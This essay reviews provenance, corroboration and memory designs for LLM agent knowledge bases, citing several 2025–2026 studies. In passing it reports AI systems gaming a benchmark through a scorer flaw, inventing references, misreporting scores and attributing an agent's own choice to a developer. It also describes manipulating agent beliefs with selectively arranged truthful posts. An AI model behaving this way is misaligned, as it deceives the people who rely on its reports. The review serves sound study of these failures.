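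He and Yu (2026), in *Stored Is Not Supported*, use this graph to define when two findings are independent. A policy decides which roots the system accepts, for example test logs but not anonymous web pages. If $R_u$ and $R_v$ are the sets of accepted roots behind findings $u$ and $v$, the findings are independent when

$$R_u \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_v \neq \varnothing, \qquad R_u \cap R_v = \varnothing$$

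Two findings corroborate each other only if each has at least one accepted root and they have none in common. Without the requirement to have a root, a note with no roots would corroborate every other finding, because it would share no roots with any of them.

### Six notes and two roots

Suppose the web shop's knowledge base holds six notes that blame the stale cache.

| Note | What the agent used to write it | Root |
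|---|---|---|
| 1. "Checkout test fails because of stale cache" | A test that passed in run A | Run A's test |
| 2. "Checkout failure again, known cache issue" | Note 1 | Run A's test |
| 3. A weekly summary of known faults | Notes 1 and 2 | Run A's test |
| 4. An answer to a developer, filed for later use | Note 3 | Run A's test |
| 5. A rule to clear the cache whenever checkout fails | Notes 3 and 4 | Run A's test |
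| 6. "Clearing the cache fixed the checkout test" | A test that passed in run B, where the agent saw no notes | Run B's test |

(The table omits the later failure that prompted note 2, because it shows that the test failed again but not why.)

Notes 1 to 5 all share a root, so together with note 6 they count as at most two pieces of evidence. The odds that the cache was to blame started at 1 to 4, and each pass doubles them. Counting all six notes would raise the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%, while counting only the two roots raises them to 1 to 1, or 50%.

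If the agent in run B had read note 1 first, note 6 would descend from both tests and fail the independence test against notes 1 to 5, even though run B produced a new result. The system could still count that result if the agent stored it as a separate observation with run B's test as its only root.

The definition drops rejected roots before comparing the sets, so two notes based mainly on the same rejected web page could pass if each also cited a different accepted document. Comparing all the roots, accepted or not, would prevent this.

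### Beliefs that support each other in a circle

Computer scientists built programs that reject circular support long before language models existed. *A Glimpse of Truth Maintenance* (Doyle, 1978) describes a system that records the reasons for each of a program's beliefs. A belief is "in" if the program can trace it to basic hypotheses through a non-circular proof, and "out" otherwise.

Suppose note 1 cites note 2 as its only reason, and note 2 cites note 1. Each reason would be valid if the other note were already accepted. But neither note has support from outside the loop, so neither is accepted, though both could still be true.

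A program can also adopt an assumption because it has no proof of the opposite. For example, it might assume that the cache is at fault. If the assumption leads to a contradiction, the system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one. It also records that those assumptions can't all be true, so that the program doesn't adopt them together again.

However, truth maintenance doesn't count sources. It needs only one non-circular proof, so if the program treated run A's pass as proof, the system would accept the cache note based on that run alone. Truth maintenance also relies on the program to supply the reasons explicitly. In *Tether*-style memory for agents, described in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), a language model has to extract these reasons from dialogue while seeing only part of the store, so it could miss some.

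Recording reasons also shows what to reconsider when the evidence changes. *PACMI* (2026) marks each memory as active, in need of verification, kept only for history, or superseded. If an agent learns that a hotel has sold out, for example, the system looks for earlier memories and decisions that this affects. He and Yu let a finding keep its support as long as one complete line of evidence survives. If run A turned out to have tested the wrong version of the shop's code, notes 1 to 5 would lose their support, but note 6 would keep its own.

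### What an agent may record and assert

He and Yu also give every record a type, which limits what it can later become.

| Group | Record types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded history | Observed event, attributed report | The log of a test, or a developer's message |
| Derived | Deterministic derivation, memory interpretation, recorded belief | A pass rate calculated from ten logs |
| Unverified | Model prior, unverified retrieval, probabilistic interpretation, hypothesis | The theory that a stale cache broke the test |

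A model prior is something the model produced from its weights. Promoting a record creates a new one, with links to everything it is based on, and leaves the old one unchanged. A record that depends directly on an unverified record can't become an observed event or an attributed report. The cache theory therefore can't become an observation, however many times an agent summarizes it.

An attributed report also requires an authenticated message from the person it names. That rule could have stopped an agent from recording its own choice as Philip Ward's decision. But the ban on promotion covers only grounded history, so the developer's policy determines whether a guess may become a recorded belief.

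A second set of rules limits what the agent may say about itself, its user and the people it deals with. These rules apply to the cache theory only if the agent presents it as part of its own history, as in "I fixed this last week by clearing the cache".

Before a reply is sent, a checking program splits it into separate claims and looks each one up. It marks each claim "supported", "unknown" or "unavailable", and adds a flag if the records conflict, have expired or can't be shown to the recipient. The agent may state a claim without qualification only if it matches a supported, current record that the recipient is allowed to see. If the records conflict, the agent must disclose the disagreement or abstain. If the result is "unknown", it may say that it has no record, but not that the claim is false. These checks should be more reliable than the "unverified" tags that some of Kwon's agents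 ignored, because the program can block a sentence however the model interprets a label.

He and Yu tried the rules on 24 cases they wrote by hand. In 19 of them, stating the claim without qualification would break the rules, and in the other five the claim was properly supported. When a claim needed corroboration, it had to have two independent roots. A simple rule that accepted everything in the store released all 19 unsafe claims, and one that checked only source tags released 18. The full checks blocked 17, reported a conflict in the other two, and passed all five supported claims.

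This shows little more than that the program follows its own rules. No language model was involved, and the program received a ready-made list of roots instead of tracing them through a graph. In practice, the hardest parts may be splitting free text into claims and recording every link correctly.

### Five analysts and one feed

Hu, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that agreement between agents can mean little when they share evidence. They built social-media feeds around 1,090 rumours from six real events. The posts were truthful and none stated the rumour as fact, but a language model had selected and arranged them to suggest it. One feed about the Charlie Hebdo attack placed a police officer, Ahmed Merabet, at the scene when the attack began and later reported his death. An agent concluded that he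 was the first victim, although no post gave the order of the deaths.

For each rumour, five analysts read the same feed and wrote down what they thought had happened. They then learned the rumour and decided whether the feed supported it. A majority vote accepted 59.6% to 75.0% of the rumours, depending on the group of models. A judge that read the feed and all five reports accepted 57.7% to 69.5%. In the Merabet case, all five analysts and the judge accepted the rumour.

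Under He and Yu's definition, the five reports can't corroborate one another because they descend from the same posts. But counting roots would not have exposed the error in any single report, since each feed contained several truthful posts. The error was the word "first", which none of the posts about Merabet supported.

*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) deals with this by splitting a memory into separate claims. "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" requires evidence that the user moved there, that the user had a new job, and that the job caused the move. Likewise, run A shows that the agent cleared the cache and that the test then passed, but it is only weak evidence for note 1's claim that the test passed because the cache was cleared.

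The experiment had no comparison group with separate feeds, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement came from sharing a feed. The feeds were also deliberately misleading, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary news. Some of the rumours were unverified rather than false, so accepting one was unjustified but not necessarily wrong.

Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that warns an agent when a feed promotes a claim but no single post establishes it. With the warning and the option to answer "uncertain", four models scored 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points higher on their decisions. However, the test contained 158 rumours and only 80 true claims, and "uncertain" counted as correct for a rumour. An agent that never accepted a claim would have scored 66%. The monitor found direct support in only 39% of the feeds for true claims, so it would also cast doubt on many sound conclusions.

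For summaries that pass between agents, Hu and colleagues suggest recording which posts support a conclusion and which connections an agent added.

### Tracing every claim in a research paper

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) applies claim-by-claim tracing to whole research papers. It describes a system, built at Google, that reads the literature, runs experiments and writes up the results. While planning a paper, the system tags each factual claim with its evidence, such as a line in a log, a score file or a cited publication. Software checks that the evidence exists and that the scores match, and a language model looks for contradictions and exaggeration. After the system has written the draft, a verifier checks each claim against its source again, because paraphrasing can introduce new errors.

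The researchers then audited 15 papers from each of five systems.

| System | Scores that matched on a rerun | Invented references | Methods that matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |

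In a separate check of ScientistOne's papers, 627 of 639 numerical claims matched the log lines they cited to within 5%. Most of the 12 failures were mistakes by the checking software, and only two to four were real mismatches.

Some of the errors would be hard to spot without tracing. One AI Scientist-v2 paper reported a score of 25.39 for a program that had scored 22.79, because the higher score came from a different version of the program. AutoResearchClaw's three invented references all came from one error in a list supplied with the software, which gave a real publication the wrong title. The system copied that entry into three papers, and a reader who found the same reference in all three might have taken the repetition as confirmation.

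The comparison probably favors ScientistOne, since the same team designed both the system and the audit and had to adapt the other four systems to the tasks. The adaptation affected AI Scientist-v2 so much that Meng and colleagues advise against comparing its last figure with the others. They also did not measure how many errors the audit missed. The audit's reference check confirms that a cited publication exists but does not test whether it supports the sentence citing it. ScientistOne's one mismatched paper described a search guided by a language model, although the submitted code never called a language model.

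### What to store, and when to raise a finding's status

A stored finding needs at least seven fields. For the first cache note, they might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Producer | The coding agent, with its model and version |
| Run | Run A |
| Roots | The log of the test that passed |
| Notes read during the run | None |
| Judge | None yet |
| Date | The dates of the test and of the note |
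| Scope | This checkout test, in this version of the code |

Some memory systems already enforce parts of this. *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation* (2026) requires every stored claim to point to at least one source passage. *MAP-Graph* (2026) automatically labels each new memory with the identifiers of the memories the agent retrieved and the sources it could see.

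Listing everything the agent read as a source for a finding is cautious, because the agent may not have relied on all of it. But for an agent such as Claude Code, which loads some of its notes at the start of every session, this can make it impossible to count independent sources, because new findings would usually trace back to the same notes. Running the agent without notes avoids this.

Software should fill in the fields for the producer, run, date and notes read, while the agent can propose the roots and scope for a judge to check. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to record what agents do, distinguishes links that software logs during a run, links that a person or model infers afterwards, and links that the agent declares. Declared links are the weakest, because a model may cite a passage it didn't use or act on a memory it never mentions.

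With these fields in place, a knowledge base could use the following procedure:

1. Store each new conclusion as a hypothesis, however confident its wording.
2. When another finding seems to support it, trace both back to their roots, including through any notes read. If either has no accepted root, or they share one, don't count the second finding as corroboration.
3. Open the roots and check that they support every part of the claim, including any "because".
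4. Ask a judge other than the producer to try to refute the claim, and record who judged it.
5. Estimate how far each independent root should shift belief, and combine the estimates. Raise the status only if the result passes a threshold chosen in advance.
6. Limit the new status to the circumstances and period that the evidence covers.
7. Recalculate when someone withdraws a root or finds a counterexample, but never because an agent retrieved the finding again.

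Step 5 is necessary because roots vary in strength. A rule requiring two roots, which He and Yu used in their test cases, would promote the cache theory while the odds were still even. One carefully designed experiment could provide stronger evidence than both of those tests. The procedure combines ideas from several systems, and no experiment described here has tested it as a whole.

### Where counting roots goes wrong

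Separate sources can share a bias. In the ScientistOne audit, three systems independently exploited a benchmark in the same way. They raised their scores by rearranging values between columns of a table, which the official scoring program didn't detect. One of the three was ScientistOne, whose paper still passed the check for broken rules because only one of five judges objected. A knowledge base could list the three runs as separate evidence that the method works, although all three depended on the same fault in the scoring program.

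Training data is another source that findings can share, and the graph usually leaves it out. Two agents may both blame a stale cache because their models learned from the same programming forums. He and Yu's scheme can record which model produced a claim, but not which training texts led to it. Treating the model as a root would make all its findings dependent, which goes too far. Discounting the findings with a method based on the effective-number formula seems more sensible, even when they come from different vendors' models.

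The opposite mistake is to dismiss a report because it shares a root with another. A second reading of run A's log might turn up something the first report left out, but that reading would not count as independent under the disjointness test. The definition, which He and Yu call conservative, suits decisions where a false confirmation would be harmful. But it can discard useful evidence, as the instruction to count each source only once did in Shao and colleagues' tests.

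Missing records can make the count too high or too low. If an agent fails to record a finding's only root, the finding can't corroborate anything, so the count may be too low. A missing link between two notes is more dangerous because it can make the count too high. If the agent in run B had read the cache theory in a code comment and nobody had logged that it read the comment, note 6 would still appear to be independent.

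Records can also be false. An attacker could publish one invented claim on several websites, and each page would look like a separate root unless someone recorded their common origin. A digital signature would show who sent a record, but not whether it was accurate or independent. An agent that can edit the folder containing its notes could also edit provenance records stored there, so the log should be somewhere the agent cannot change it. Wang and colleagues found no reported safeguards against later alteration of records in the descriptions of the monitoring and provenance systems they reviewed.

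## Whether to store conclusions or the records behind them

A knowledge base with full provenance holds both a finding and the record of the run that produced it, so a developer has to decide which one the agent should read in later tasks. Findings are shorter and easier to apply, but the record contains details that the producer dropped or misread.

### What stored lessons have achieved

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the strongest cases for storing conclusions. After each task, the agent's own model judges whether the run succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. It then writes up to three short lessons, which are strategies if the run succeeded and warnings if it failed. On a new task, the system finds the most similar past task and adds its lessons to the prompt. In one example, an agent without memory was asked for the date of a shopper's first purchase,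 checked only the table of recent orders, and gave the wrong date. An agent with a stored lesson went through the full order history and found the right one.

The table shows the share of tasks solved on WebArena, which tests agents on websites, and on SWE-bench Verified, which tests them on software repairs. Synapse shows the agent past successful runs instead of lessons.

| Test and model | No memory | Past runs (Synapse) | Lessons (ReasoningBank) |
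|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.5% | 42.1% | 48.8% |
| WebArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.7% | 47.7% | 53.9% |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7% | 42.6% | 46.3% |
| SWE-bench, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 35.4% | 38.8% |
| SWE-bench, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.0% | 53.4% | 57.4% |

Lessons did better than past runs in every row. ReasoningBank also learns from failures, which Synapse ignores, but that explains only part of the difference. On WebArena's shopping tasks, ReasoningBank scored 46.5% using lessons from successful runs alone, compared with 40.6% for Synapse.

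The judge was right about only 72.7% of the shopping runs, so the lessons helped despite many wrong labels. Ouyang and colleagues also simulated other judges by flipping correct labels at random, and success hardly changed between 70% and 90% judge accuracy. Random flips are a mild test, though, because a real judge tends to misjudge similar runs in the same way, which could produce several lessons with the same mistake. Success on the shopping tasks fell from 49.7% with lessons from one past task to 44.4% with lessons from four.

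*Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes ACE, which keeps its lessons in one long playbook that the agent reads before every task. A Generator attempts the task, a Reflector draws lessons from the run, and a Curator turns them into short entries. Ordinary software then adds the entries without rewriting the rest. This avoids a failure the researchers saw when a model rewrote all its notes at each step. In a single step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (words or parts of words) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without notes.

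On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps, ACE raised the average score from 42.4% to 57.2% without access to correct answers, and to 59.4% with them. DeepSeek-V3.1 was used for all three roles. Adding the separate Reflector raised the score by only 1.7 points in a simpler version of the system, so dividing the work among copies of one model explains little of the gain. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* (2026) later described a method that needs 4.8 times fewer runs than ACE.

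ACE depends on good feedback. In AppWorld, the code either runs or crashes, so the Reflector has a result to check its output against. FiNER, a test of labeling terms in financial documents, provides no such signal. When ACE updated its playbook during that test without access to the correct answers, accuracy fell from 70.7% to 67.3%, whereas it rose to 76.7% when the answers were available.

Each playbook entry also has counters for how often the Generator marked it helpful or harmful. Unless the task's outcome decides the mark, a rising "helpful" count records only the Generator's own opinion of a finding it applied, which is close to self-citation.

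### Earlier verdicts and falling variance

*Reasoning Graphs* (Penaroza, 2026) attaches conclusions to individual pieces of evidence. An agent answers questions from 20 retrieved passages and marks each passage as used or rejected, with a reason. When a passage is retrieved again, the system shows the agent its past judgments of that passage, but only from runs that ended in a correct answer. A second component stops retrieving passages that the agent nearly always rejects.

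On 1,100 questions that require several steps of reasoning, the system raised accuracy from 64.5% to 68.1%. It made no difference when the agent had seen none of the passages before, but when the agent had seen at least half of them, accuracy rose from 77.6% to 88.2%, or 47% fewer errors on the same questions.

The agent's verdicts also became more stable. Penaroza repeated 30 questions ten times each, and the rate of identical verdicts on all 20 passages rose from 88% to 95% when the agent could see the history. Over a series of questions, the agent's agreement with the majority of its earlier verdicts rose from 90% to 97%. But the agent had just read that majority in its prompt, so this agreement partly measures how closely it follows the prompt.

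Stable verdicts can be stably wrong. If an agent blames the cache with probability $p$, two runs reach the same verdict with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This formula gives the same result for $p$ and $1-p$, so an agent that is right 90% of the time scores the same as one that is wrong 90% of the time. Suppose an agent blames the cache in 60% of its runs, but in 95% after reading its earlier verdicts. The chance that two runs agree rises from 52% to about 91%. If the timing bug is the real cause, the agent's accuracy falls from 40% to 5%.

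In Penaroza's experiment, the verdicts became perfectly stable on 20 questions. They led to a consistently correct answer on 15 of these, a consistently wrong answer on one, and answers that varied on four. However, the system had an answer key showing which earlier answers were correct, and an agent at work usually has none.

Penaroza tested this dependence with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 387 questions that share many passages, flipping some of the outcome labels at random. With correct labels, accuracy was 56.6%, compared with 52.2% for an agent without history. Accuracy was 52.5% with 20% of the labels wrong and 52.7% with 30% wrong, so nearly all the benefit was gone. ReasoningBank's judge was wrong about 27% of the time, which is between those two error rates. The estimates are rough, since three runs with 10% wrong labels ranged from 53.0% to 59.9%.

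An agent can reach a correct answer even if some of the verdicts behind it are wrong. In Penaroza's example, an agent relies on a passage about the wrong film but reaches the right answer through other passages. Under the stated rule, that mistaken verdict would later count in the passage's favor, although the example then shows the passage as rejected.

Agreement between separate runs is more informative. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions. When a model took at most two different sequences of actions across the ten runs, it was right 82% to 87% of the time. When it took four or more, it was right 41% to 65% of the time. Much of the difference came from question difficulty, and 61% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions it handled consistently. Mehta also assumes that the runs are independent, and notes that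 a shared database modified by earlier runs would violate this. The same problem applies to a knowledge base, because earlier runs modify what later runs read.

### How a deleted rule comes back

Wang and colleagues argue in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that stored rules can return after being deleted, through a process they call error reproduction. An agent follows a faulty rule, the rule shapes the run, and a model that later draws lessons from the run writes the rule again.

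Suppose the web shop's agent follows the rule "clear the cache whenever checkout fails" in 20 runs, and because of the timing bug, the test passes in about nine of them. If a developer then deletes the rule, the nine logs still show the agent clearing the cache and the test then passing. A model that extracts lessons from successful runs will probably write the same rule again. If another agent has already derived a second rule from those logs, deleting the first leaves the second in place.

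Wang and colleagues break this process into three probabilities. Let $q$ be the chance that the runs a model learns from include one made with a faulty rule in the prompt. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that the model then writes a faulty rule, and $\eta$ the chance that the knowledge base admits it. A faulty rule enters by this route with probability

$$q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

If the three are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, this happens in one in ten attempts to write a rule. It never happens if any of them is zero, so a developer could prevent it by excluding the affected runs or by using a judge that rejects every faulty rule. A provenance graph makes the first option feasible because it records which rules the agent read during each run.

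The evidence that this happens in practice is weak. The researchers flagged a rule as faulty if the success rate was at least five points lower on tasks where the agent retrieved it than on other tasks. Rules derived from runs that used a flagged rule were flagged more often in most of six settings, by up to 55 percentage points. But an agent may retrieve some rules mainly on difficult tasks, which would make both the old and new rules look faulty. Wang and colleagues also lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable the differences are.

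### Building guidance and throwing it away

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, stores runs and outcomes but no rules. For each new task, the agent chooses one of four ways to use the records:

- It reads up to five similar runs directly.
- It extracts patterns of action from successful runs.
- It draws up a plan from successful runs.
- It writes warnings from failed runs, with one successful run for contrast if available.

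The last three require an extra call to the model. After the task, the agent discards the guidance and stores only the new run, its outcome, and which method it chose. To choose a method, it looks up as many as ten similar past attempts and normally picks the method with the highest score:

$$\hat{r} + 0.5\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{r}$ is the method's average reward, weighted toward similar and recent attempts. $N$ is the number of attempts the agent looked up, and $n$ is how many of them used the method. A success is worth 1 and a failure 0, minus 0.05 for an extra call. The second term favors methods the agent has rarely tried.

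In an illustration, an agent has to heat an egg and put it on a table. It finds three failed runs, including one in which it tried to heat a tomato it was not holding. It writes a warning to pick up the object first, follows the warning, and then deletes it.

Wang and colleagues compared Anti-Persistence with memories that kept only runs, only rules, or both. They tested three open models on household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop) and elementary science (ScienceWorld). After each system completed ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, they froze its memory and tested it on new tasks. Reflexion is an older method in which an agent writes reflections on its failures.

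| Model and test | No memory | Reflexion | Runs | Rules | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout, ALFWorld | 29.3% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | **54.7%** |
| Llama 4 Scout, WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | **46.3%** |
| Llama 4 Scout, ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 22.8% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | **30.6%** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ALFWorld | 70.4% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | **96.0%** |
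| Qwen3-Coder-Next, WebShop | 36.0% | 47.3% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | **54.0%** |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 33.9% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | **52.6%** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ALFWorld | 72.7% | **98.0%** | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, WebShop | 43.3% | 50.0% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | **53.3%** |
| Gemma 4 31B, ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 44.5% | 51.7% | 46.7% | **56.3%** | 54.1% |

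Anti-Persistence averaged 59.9%, compared with 53.5% for runs alone and 49.0% for rules alone. It scored lower in two of the nine comparisons, both with Gemma. Reflexion was 0.7 points ahead on ALFWorld, and the memory with both runs and rules was 2.2 points ahead on ScienceWorld. Both gaps are small, as is Anti-Persistence's one-point lead with Llama on WebShop.

The paper's title overstates the case against stored rules. A memory with only rules did better than no memory in all nine settings. The title fits the narrower result that adding rules to a memory of runs lowered success in seven of the nine.

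Runs also did better than rules in seven settings, but Ouyang and colleagues found that lessons did better than runs. The two groups used different tasks, models and ways of writing lessons, and neither tested the other's system, so the conflict is unresolved. Web browsing logs may be too long and cluttered to use directly.

A cleaner test kept Anti-Persistence's way of writing guidance and changed only whether the agent stored the guidance. Storing it lowered success in all four settings, by 3.3 and 6.7 points with Qwen and by 12.3 and 28.0 points with Llama. The test shows that storing the guidance did harm, but not whether the guidance was wrong or merely unsuited to later tasks.

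Having a stronger model vet the rules gave mixed results. On WebShop, GPT-5.5 judged each new rule before it could enter the knowledge base, and the success rate of a rules-only memory rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the approved rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. Those rules stayed fixed throughout the test, so the drop is not evidence of error reproduction.

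Wang and colleagues acknowledge that errors can still return through the stored runs. Temporary guidance affects what the agent does, and the resulting run stays in memory. Two of the methods also retrieve only successful runs. In the web shop, an agent using one of them might see five runs in which it cleared the cache and the test passed, and none of the runs in which the test still failed. Every record would be accurate, yet a fix that works less than half the time would seem to work every time.

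### Keeping rival conclusions

BeliefMem, which stores rival explanations with a probability for each, is a compromise between storing a single conclusion and storing only records. A new explanation starts between 0.7 and 0.9. When an observation supports an explanation that has probability $p$, Liao and colleagues update it with a rule called noisy-OR:

$$p_{\text{new}} = \min\big(1-(1-p)(1-\Delta),\; 0.99\big)$$

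A language model estimates $\Delta$ (delta), the strength of the new support. If the first timeout gives "API X failed" a probability of 0.7 and each later one has a $\Delta$ of 0.7, the probability rises to 0.91, then 0.973, then the maximum of 0.99.

The formula treats every observation as independent, but the agent's own actions can link them. An agent that believes the cache theory will clear the cache each time, so it keeps repeating one ambiguous experiment and never runs the one that would show whether the theory is right.

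Choosing an action because of a belief is not a problem in itself, since Bayesian updating can account for it. The update compares how likely the result was under each explanation, given that action and everything already observed. That is why a pass after clearing the cache only doubles the odds. Noisy-OR cannot make that adjustment, because it has no term for how likely the result would be if the explanation were false. It would also count the agent's own remark about "the known cache issue" as new support if the model extracts it as such.

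When an observation supports a rival explanation, BeliefMem cuts the current explanation's confidence score to 0.25, however much support it had. One more observation of strength 0.7 in favor of the original explanation raises its score to 0.775 and cuts the rival's to 0.25. The most recent observation therefore largely decides which explanation leads, much as in the single-conclusion memories that Liao and colleagues criticize. But the agent can still see both explanations, which may be enough to make it test the weaker one. The researchers describe the scores as meant for ranking, not as calibrated probabilities.

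The system still performed well. On ALFWorld, it solved 59.9% of tasks with half of the memory data, compared with 54.0% for the best rival system and 22.4% without memory. With all the data, its success on unfamiliar layouts fell from 61.2% to 53.8%. When the researchers planted false conclusions, BeliefMem corrected nearly twice as many as a memory that stored single conclusions, and took 4.75 steps on average to do so. Its lead was much smaller on long conversations, where it scored 42.4 points, compared with 41.0 for the best published rival result with the same model.

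### When a stored conclusion is safe to reuse

An agent that discards every conclusion loses the useful ones too. In a small test by Wang and colleagues, Qwen solved about 7 of 30 AppWorld tasks without stored skills, 12 with correct skills and 6 with incorrect ones. It therefore makes sense to keep a conclusion when the agent can easily check whether it is correct.

A stored conclusion is safest when it comes with a mechanical check that the agent can rerun before relying on it. For a finding such as "this formula counts refunds twice", the agent can store a small example with a known total and run it again whenever someone changes the code. The check must be able to expose a false conclusion. For the cache note, the agent would have to rerun the test several times without clearing the cache.

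Without such a check, it matters whether using a stored conclusion would reveal that it is wrong. If an agent wrongly expects a command to work, it will get an error message when it tries the command. But if it wrongly stores "avoid API X", it won't call the API and so won't discover the mistake. Warnings therefore need an expiry date or an occasional deliberate test more than instructions do.

The current task must also fall within the recorded scope, and the agent should be able to undo the action. The knowledge base should keep the original record so that someone can reconsider the conclusion. ReasoningBank already stores each run with the lessons drawn from it, but puts only the lessons into the prompt. The agent therefore doesn't retrieve both, a combination that did badly in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

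### What deriving it again costs

Building new guidance for each task did not take more model calls on average. Anti-Persistence averaged about 9.3 calls per task, compared with 9.5 for runs alone, 9.5 for runs and rules together, and 10.2 for rules alone. However, it used the fewest calls in only one of the nine settings. Low counts can also be misleading, because an agent that gives up early makes few calls. On ScienceWorld, Llama with both runs and rules in memory made 1.15 calls per task and solved 7.2% of the tasks.

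Wang and colleagues counted calls rather than tokens, and a call that reads five full runs can be long. But an agent that reads the runs directly has to keep them in its prompt at every step, so either approach could use more tokens. Ouyang and colleagues counted tokens and found that ReasoningBank used 4.3% more per task than an agent without memory, including the tokens for judging runs and writing lessons, while Synapse's past runs added 15%.

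Stored conclusions are also cheaper to use because a provider can reuse its processing of text that stays the same between tasks. In a test of ACE with GPT-5.1, this reuse covered 91.8% of the input and cut the input bill by 82.6%. Guidance written for a single task saves much less because it changes with every task.

These costs are worth paying if deriving a conclusion again makes it sufficiently more reliable. Let $w$ be the chance that the stored conclusion is wrong, $w'$ the chance that a newly derived one is, $L$ the loss from acting on a wrong conclusion, and $c$ the cost of deriving it again. It pays to do so when

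$$(w - w')\,L > c$$

If a wrong diagnosis wastes $50 of a developer's time and an extra model call costs two cents, the call pays for itself if it lowers the chance of error by more than one in 2,500. But having the same model reread the same log may not lower that chance at all, since the model is likely to repeat its mistake. Rerunning the test costs more than rereading the log, but it can produce a result the log does not contain.
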